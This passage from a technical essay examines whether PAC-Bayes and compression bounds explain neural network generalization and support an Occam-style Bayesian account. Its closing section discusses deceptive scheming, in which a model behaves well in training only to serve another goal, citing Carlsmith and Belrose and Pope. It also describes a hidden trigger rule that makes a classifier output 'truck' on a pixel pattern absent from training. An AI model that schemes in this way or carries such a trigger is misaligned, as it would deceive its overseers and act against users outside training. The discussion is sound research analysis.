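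This threshold depends heavily on the choice of bound. The version of Catoni's bound in the calculation is loose when errors are rare, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that tighter bounds should require less of the prior. With the Langford–Seeger inequality, the prior needs to give models without training errors a probability of only about 10^−388 for the same guarantee. Labeling the images at random would fit them all with a probability of 10^−60,000, which is still far too low.

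Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit the success of Lotfi and colleagues' bounds to the idea that good networks are compressible, rather than to any insight from PAC-Bayes. This fairly describes where the information comes from, but the bounds are still informative. If a code chosen in advance can briefly describe a network that fits the training data well, a compression bound implies that the network will also do well on new data. That condition could have failed, and it does fail for random labels. The bound can't explain why a code that nobody designed for photographs of animals and vehicles suits them so well.

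Their criticism is more damaging for priors learned from part of the data. In 13 of the 14 published results they re-examined for such priors, training only on the part used for the prior and testing on the rest gave a tighter guarantee than PAC-Bayes did.

### Guarantees for unmodified networks

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) tried to remove the gap between compressed and original networks by computing bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet classifiers with 8 to 645 million weights. Their method, which uses no prior or compression code, divides the input space into 200 regions, counts the training images in each, and adds a penalty to the training error. The penalty shrinks as the number of images grows and as the images spread more evenly over the regions.

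The bound depends on the model only through its training error, so every network gets the same penalty for a given set of regions. The penalty is 36.65 percentage points with regions around random points in the input space, 32.0 with regions based on another network's internal features, and 26.5 with regions fitted to the ImageNet validation images. The best certified bounds on error are about 30 percent.

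A penalty that doesn't depend on the model can't be this small if the model was fitted to the data. Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 on the same number of ImageNet images with random labels, and its training error was 4.8 percent. The regions depend on the images and not the labels, so Than and Phan's bound would certify an error rate of at most 41.5 percent. The actual error rate on new data was 99.9 percent. A simpler counterexample is a lookup table that stores the training images with their labels and returns a random label for any other image. The bound would certify an error rate of at most 36.65 percent for it. The theorem therefore can't hold as stated for models that depend on the sample.

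The problem seems to be a step that Than and Phan describe as the key novelty of their proof. They treat the model as fixed, average over possible training sets, and only then average over models. This is correct for a model chosen independently of the training set. But a lookup table determines its training set exactly, so fixing the table also fixes the sample, leaving nothing to average over. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds include a penalty for the model's description because training makes the model depend on the sample.

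All 30 networks have test errors below their certificates, but they were trained on true labels, so this doesn't test the theorem. The certificates also rank networks by training error alone. A vision transformer with a training error of 3.5 percent gets a certificate of 40.1 percent, and a RegNet with a training error of 5.6 percent gets 42.2 percent. The vision transformer has the lower certificate, but its test error is 20.3 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for the RegNet.

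Than and Phan present this computable bound as a certificate. For understanding generalization, they point instead to a more general version that includes the model's expected error in each region. One of its components, which they call alignment, had a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. Alignment is the sum of the regional errors, each weighted by the square root of the region's share of the images. Test error is the same sum weighted by the shares themselves. Since Than and Phan measured the regional errors on the validation set, the high correlation is mostly between test error and a slightly different weighting of the same errors.

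### Wilson's replies

Wilson answers common objections by noting that the bounds assume little. They hold for any prior fixed in advance and any training method, and their formula doesn't include the number of weights.

These replies fully answer the complaint that PAC-Bayes applies only to Bayesian learning, or only when the prior is correct. They also answer the objection that having a billion weights is enough to make a network's bound vacuous. In practice, they are enough to set aside Livni and Moran's theorem too, because a valid bound with a small penalty holds regardless of what happens on other data sources.

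These replies don't answer Picard-Weibel and colleagues, who accept that a bound is valid for any prior fixed in advance but ask what makes it tight. A tight bound needs a prior that gives enough probability to models that fit the data, whether or not the prior contains the truth. The replies also don't address the compressed network's large training error. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has a training error close to zero, but its stored file takes up megabytes, so a bound based on the size of that file is vacuous.

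Wilson claims that generalization never required rethinking, and the inequalities had indeed existed for decades. But they don't determine how small the penalty will be for a trained network, and nobody showed until 2017 that it could be small enough to give a nonvacuous bound for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

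## Whether the bounds support an Occam-style Bayesian account

A small penalty shows that someone has described a trained network, or a compressed stand-in for it, in few bits. The Occam-style Bayesian account goes further. It combines four claims, each of which could be true even if the next one is false:

- A network that fits its training data has a short code.
- Ordinary training tends to find networks with short codes.
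- Training works roughly like Bayesian updating from a prior.
- The prior resembles Solomonoff's, which favors functions that short programs can produce.

The computed bounds bear on these claims to different degrees:

| Kind of bound | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Compression after training in a small subspace (CIFAR-10 in 1.2 KB) | A short code exists |
| Quantization after ordinary training (GPT-2, LLaMA-2) | Ordinary training reaches networks whose codes are short relative to the data |
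| Requential coding | The same, with much shorter codes, for students trained on a teacher's text |
| Probability that random weights fit the data | Random networks fit true labels more often than random labels |
| Short prompts for a pretrained model | A short code exists for someone who already has the pretrained model |

Subspace training provides little evidence about which networks ordinary training favors, because it restricts the optimizer to networks with short codes. The function-space bound, which uses the probability that random weights fit the data, assumes Bayesian updating and does not test that assumption. The evidence that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling comes from separate experiments.

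The computed bounds don't test the resemblance to Solomonoff's prior, because their penalty comes from the length of a file produced by an ordinary compressor. Defining the prior directly by that compressor, without mentioning Kolmogorov complexity, would give the same number.

### A soft preference in a flexible model

Wilson makes the general case for the account with what he calls soft inductive biases. A hard bias rules some functions out, as when someone allows only straight lines. A soft bias allows every function but prefers some to others. His main example is a polynomial of high degree, trained to minimize

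(misfit to the data) + Σ γ^j · w_j²

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. High powers cost more, so the polynomial uses them only if the data require it. Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 15 trained this way with ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15, on three problems and with training sets of many sizes. The penalized polynomial did as well as the better of the other two, or better than both, in every case. A version with degree 150 described structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise exactly.

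Zhang and colleagues had found this combination surprising in neural networks. The polynomial shows that it can occur without anything specific to them. But the polynomial's training objective explicitly includes the preference, while an ordinary network's does not, so one has to show that the network's architecture and training supply it. Wilson suggests that simple solutions occupy flat regions, which take up a growing share of weight space as networks get larger. He calls the reason larger models seem to prefer compressible solutions a "fascinating open question."

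He also writes that larger models take less memory to store after training than smaller ones. The computed codes support this only under some conditions. Wider CIFAR-10 classifiers took more space when compressed, but Qiu and colleagues found that larger models had shorter codes than smaller models with the same loss.

The prior in a bound need not be one that the training method uses, which weakens the bounds as evidence about training. A trained network might have a short code only because the data follow a simple rule. To show that the network itself is biased toward simple rules, researchers would need to test it before training, or train it on data that several rules fit equally well.

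### Simple data and simple networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data tend to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward it. Under David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem, every learner is right on exactly half of the unseen inputs, averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels to a set of inputs. Goldblum and colleagues respond that real labelings have short descriptions, unlike almost all of the labelings in that average.

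They make the role of compression explicit in a theorem of their own. Suppose n labels are drawn at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has a training loss of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n) · ( K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂ 1/δ + c )

where K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. For 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a classifier with a complexity of 10,000 bits can't get its loss below about 2.16 nats, compared with 2.30 for random guessing. Any short classifier that does much better is proof that the labels aren't random.

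To test whether the preference for simple functions is general, Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, into images. Each row became an image with one pixel per column. They then trained small convolutional networks on the images. Such networks detect patterns among neighboring pixels, which these images don't have. The networks still generalized, and compression bounds came close to their test error. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to a preference for low complexity. However, they also compressed the labels of such tables with fully connected networks, so the results may be due more to the tables than to convolution.

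Their experiments with language models test the preference for simplicity more directly. They generated integer sequences from formulas built with addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, and the largest version, with 175 billion weights, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did. However, GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text, and people write down simple sequences more often than complicated ones, so the preference may partly reflect the training data.

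Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. The models generated ten-token sequences using only two distinct tokens, and a sequence counted as simple if it repeated a short block. Simple sequences were again exponentially more common, so this preference exists before any training. But the test couldn't detect a preference for short programs in general, because some short programs produce output that never settles into a repeating pattern, such as the binary digits of π.

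### What past success cannot justify

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) reply to Goldblum and colleagues in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, asking what complexity is measured against and why anyone should expect it to be low. Their version of the no-free-lunch argument uses only counting. Suppose a function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and we have seen its value on m of them. Then k^(n−m) functions agree with those observations. For any unseen input, the same number of these functions, k^(n−m−1), give each possible value, so the data alone favor no prediction.

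In their example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these values. One is f(x) = x, which most people would guess and which gives f(0) = 0. Another is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which gives f(0) = 9. Both functions belong to small classes with 361 members, so a theorem about class size gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

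Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple guesses doesn't justify preferring them, because expecting that success to continue is itself a prediction from a sample. If we treat each past problem as one data point, the same counting shows that past problems don't favor any answer to the next one. The same is true of evolution, because if the first creatures had computed functions drawn uniformly from all possible ones, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth. Any learner that beats chance must therefore start with a bias that didn't come from data.

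### The regret theorem

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias toward accessible predictors, which are those a short program can produce using all the information someone already has. They call this information a vantage point. For example, the text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of bits to write out, but someone whose computer can download it needs only a short command to produce it.

Let q be an infinite string holding the available information, and let U be a universal computer that can read q. M^q(x) is the probability that U's output begins with the data x when U runs a program made of random bits. Using M^q to predict each next bit is Solomonoff induction with q added.

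Solomonoff induction's guarantee rests on a property of every weighted mixture of predictors. If a predictor has weight w, the mixture gives any data at least w times the probability that the predictor does. The mixture's total log loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than the predictor's. Under Solomonoff's weights, log₂(1/w) is roughly the length of the predictor's program in bits.

Ebtekar and colleagues sharpen this. For every predictor p and every sequence x,

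loss(M^q, x) − loss(p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + constant

where I^q(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to p's code shortens the description of x for someone who already has q. A predictor whose code contains a million irrelevant random bits gains nothing from them, although its program is long. To do much better than M^q, a predictor must already contain information about these particular data that q lacks. They also prove that no short program can create such information, so an engineer who has only q can't write a predictor that does much better.

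The theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative would predict much better than M^q, which could still predict badly. M^q is also uncomputable, so applying the theorem to neural networks requires evidence that they come close to M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that wide networks with random weights disproportionately compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute, but they leave open whether this bias extends to all short programs.

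Leaving CLIP's weights out of the code for a prompt does make sense from this vantage point, since they are part of the information someone already has.

### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that calling a function simple means no more than calling it probable. Codes and priors are interchangeable, so any preference is a preference for short descriptions in some language. Daniel Herrmann made a related argument in 2020. He proved a theorem that nearly copies a standard one about simple hypotheses but would equally well justify preferring complex ones. A compression bound would likewise still hold if the shortest codewords went to the most complicated functions, although it would probably be useless.

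A suitable choice of language can make the Kolmogorov complexity of a particular network almost anything. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity appeal to the invariance theorem, which bounds the difference between an object's complexities in two universal languages by a constant that depends on the length of a translator between them. The difference per symbol vanishes as the data grow longer, but for a single network the constant can matter a great deal. An interpreter for a full programming language takes far more than the 10,000 bits of the best CIFAR-10 code, so the constant can be larger than the network's entire code length.

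The bounds take the architecture as given, so the code length leaves out the bits needed to describe it. Goldblum and colleagues cite a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits in 280 characters of code, or about 2,240 bits. Adding that many bits to the CIFAR-10 code length would raise the square-root penalty by about 3 percentage points. But those 280 characters work only on a computer that already has PyTorch, a large software library for neural networks.

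This undermines the claim that networks share Solomonoff's notion of simplicity, though it doesn't invalidate any of the bounds. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable learning method, one can design a universal computer for which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Saying that networks approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules nothing out unless the universal computer is specified.

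*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), by the philosopher Neth, adds that two common replies to objections conflict. Defenders say that different choices of language lead to the same predictions in the long run, and that Solomonoff's method can be approximated even though it is uncomputable. But the computable approximations don't share its long-run behavior. An argument that Sterkenburg traces to Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half, so the predictor never learns the sequence.

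Sterkenburg applies this criticism to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which measured simplicity with a Lempel–Ziv compressor. He accepts that it's interesting, and possibly significant, if random networks favor functions that this compressor shortens. But he objects to treating the compressor as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity, and would rather ask which kinds of data suit this preference. The paper discusses his earlier objections and leaves the philosophical question open. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity. Their vantage point replaces the arbitrary choice of language with one that depends on who is predicting.

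Sterkenburg defends one version of Occam's razor in a 2025 article quoted in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He argues that learning theory justifies a preference for simplicity as a means to an end, without assuming that the truth is simple. A compression bound works this way, since it makes training error a reliable guide to risk for models with short codes, even if none of those models is good.

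In practice, code lengths are also hard to read as complexities because they are only upper limits. If a network's million weights came from a pseudorandom generator, no standard compressor could shorten the file, although a short program and a seed would reproduce it exactly. A long code therefore doesn't show that a network is complex, and comparing the codes of two networks doesn't show which is simpler. The contrast between true and random labels is safer, because almost no random labeling has a short code in any language fixed in advance.

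### Where PAC-Bayes and Bayes' rule diverge

PAC-Bayes bounds support Bayesian updating only in part. The Bayesian posterior minimizes Catoni's bound when the loss is logarithmic and λ = n, but *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* notes that with this choice of λ, some versions of the bound never converge to the training loss, however large the sample.

Suppose a classifier never gives any class a probability below 0.1 percent, so its loss lies between 0 and 6.9 nats. If its training loss is 0.1 nats, Catoni's bound with λ = n stays at about 0.66 nats even with unlimited data. With λ = √n, a standard version of the bound converges to the training loss, but the distribution that minimizes it gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule would.

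For error rates, the difference affects learning as well as bounds. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) constructs a problem in which Bayesian learning never finds the best classifier, however much data it gets. Suppose one good classifier with a short code is wrong on 20 percent of inputs, and the alternatives are an infinite list of bad classifiers. The bad classifiers are all correct on a random 30 percent of inputs and guess independently on the rest, so each has an error rate of 35 percent.

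With n training examples, a bad classifier makes no errors if about 0.7n coin flips all come out right. One of the first 2^(0.7n) or so classifiers on the list will probably make no errors by luck, and its position on the list takes about 0.7n bits to write down. The good classifier takes almost no bits to describe, but recording which 20 percent of the labels it gets wrong takes 0.72n bits. The total message is shorter with the lucky classifier, so minimum description length selects it, as do the usual Bayesian methods.

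Minimizing a compression bound selects the good classifier. The square-root penalty for 0.7n bits is about 49 percentage points, so the lucky classifier's bound is about 49 percent. The good classifier's bound approaches 20 percent as n grows.

The Bayesian methods fail because they assume that the best classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every input, which isn't true here. With a correct model of the noise they would succeed. But people rarely have one, and Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, worked out how much harm this can do. They studied learners that choose Q to minimize

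n·H(r(Q)) + λ·KL(Q‖P)

where r(Q) is the training error and H(r) is the number of bits per label needed to record errors that occur at rate r. With λ = 1, this is close to ordinary Bayesian inference. If the best available error rate is L, the learner's error rate can then stay as high as 1 − 2^(−H(L)) in the limit of unlimited data. For L = 20 percent, that is 39 percent.

No fixed value of λ solves the problem. The weight on the divergence has to grow with the sample size, ideally at a rate of roughly √n, so Bayes' rule penalizes complexity too lightly for this purpose. If the weight grows faster than n, the learner largely ignores the data. The problem disappears without label noise, since H(0) = 0, so it needn't arise for clean image labels. However, these results show that the theorem doesn't by itself support the account, because a learner could update exactly by Bayes' rule, from a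 prior that favors short codes, and still generalize much worse than one that minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound.

### A good prior and a good posterior

The function-space bound depends on the marginal likelihood of the training labels. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* argues that this quantity measures something other than how well the trained model will predict.

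The marginal likelihood also counts the predictions a learner made when it had seen little data. Suppose one learner gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. Another gives the first 100 correct labels a probability of 0.1 each, then works out the rule and gives the next 900 a probability of 0.99. The total loss is about 105 nats for the first learner and 239 for the second, so the first has a much higher marginal likelihood, even though the second will do better on new data.

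The paper used an approximation to the marginal likelihood to compare networks with different architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior over weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood had better test accuracy. As the prior got wider, the correlation became negative, although the width had little effect on the accuracy itself. This may be partly because the approximation is sensitive to the width of the prior. Leaving out the early predictions gave a much more reliable measure, just as learning a prior from part of the data tightens a PAC-Bayes bound.

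A higher marginal likelihood gives a stronger guarantee, so a high value is still good evidence that a network will generalize. But a low value may only mean that the prior put little weight on good solutions and the data quickly shifted weight to them. This is a real possibility for a flexible model with a soft preference for simplicity.

### Measuring simplicity by volume

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notion of simplicity that doesn't depend on a programming language. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. A function counts as simple if it takes up a large volume in the space of weights, so that specifying it requires little precision.

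Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose error, measured as KL divergence from the true distribution, is at most ε. For small ε, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is now the learning coefficient. If a model has two weights and its error is w₁² + w₂², the volume is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If w₂ has no effect and the error is just w₁², the volume is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Each weight that contributes its own squared term to the error adds 1/2 to λ, and redundancy among the weights lowers λ.

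Urdshals and colleagues assign each distribution a codeword whose length is the negative logarithm of its share of the volume. With n examples, a precision of about ε = 1/n is enough, because finer differences can't be detected from the data. They prove that the message encoding both the model and the data is then about λ·ln n nats longer than an ideal code for the data, apart from smaller terms. For a network with a million weights and no redundancy, trained on 50,000 images, the excess would be 5.4 million nats. The labels of CIFAR-10 take only about 115,000 nats to write out, so such a code could give a nonvacuous bound only if redundancy reduced λ to about a fiftieth of its maximum.

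This measure also avoids part of the rescaling objection to flatness. Rescaling by a fixed factor multiplies every nearby volume by a constant, which leaves the exponent λ unchanged.

Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with the compressibility of Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. Models with higher estimates could be compressed less before their loss rose by a set amount. For quantization, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so the comparison tests both the estimates and the theory. The theorem assumes independent data and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly, and the researchers did not compute any generalization bounds.

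The results support the idea that some solutions are compressible because of the shape of the loss around them, and Bayesian updating would favor such solutions because of their volume. But this simplicity is relative to the architecture. A function with a short program may occupy a tiny volume in a network that isn't suited to it, as when someone shuffles the pixels before training a convolutional network.

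### Behavior outside the training distribution

All the bounds for classifiers apply only to new examples from the training distribution, and the token-level bounds for language models don't even cover new contexts. Two models with the same guarantee can therefore behave differently on other inputs. Suppose someone adds a 500-bit rule that makes the best compressed CIFAR-10 classifier output "truck" whenever a particular pattern of pixels appears in a corner. If the pattern never occurs in the training distribution, the risk is unchanged and the square-root penalty rises by about 0.7 percentage points. A rule of that size would barely change the bound for a language model evaluated on billions of tokens.

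Goldblum and colleagues likewise study learning problems on which a learner fails, which they distinguish from individual inputs outside the training distribution. The regret theorem applies more broadly than the bounds because it holds for every sequence, including one whose source changes partway through. But it limits only the total loss of a predictor that is shown the correct answer after each step, so the predictor can still make a bad mistake just after the change.

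If training favors simple functions, that preference might help predict behavior in new situations, and writers on AI alignment have tried to use it that way. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith discusses whether training could produce a model that behaves well only because doing so serves some other goal. He considers the argument that a great many goals would motivate such behavior, so training could pick an especially simple one, but he doubts that the gain in simplicity would be large. In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to a related argument that counts the possible goals. They point out that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks can't generalize, because most functions that fit the training data fail on new data.

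The bounds support Belrose and Pope on that point. A function drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the data would almost certainly have no short code, whereas researchers have found short codes for networks that fit their data fairly well. But the bounds can't show which of two goals a model has if both lead to the same behavior in training. The goals' code lengths might differ by a few hundred bits or less, and which goal has the shorter code could depend on the language used to encode them. A goal that can be stated briefly in English might take much longer to state in terms of a network's internal features, and none of the computed bounds measures either length.
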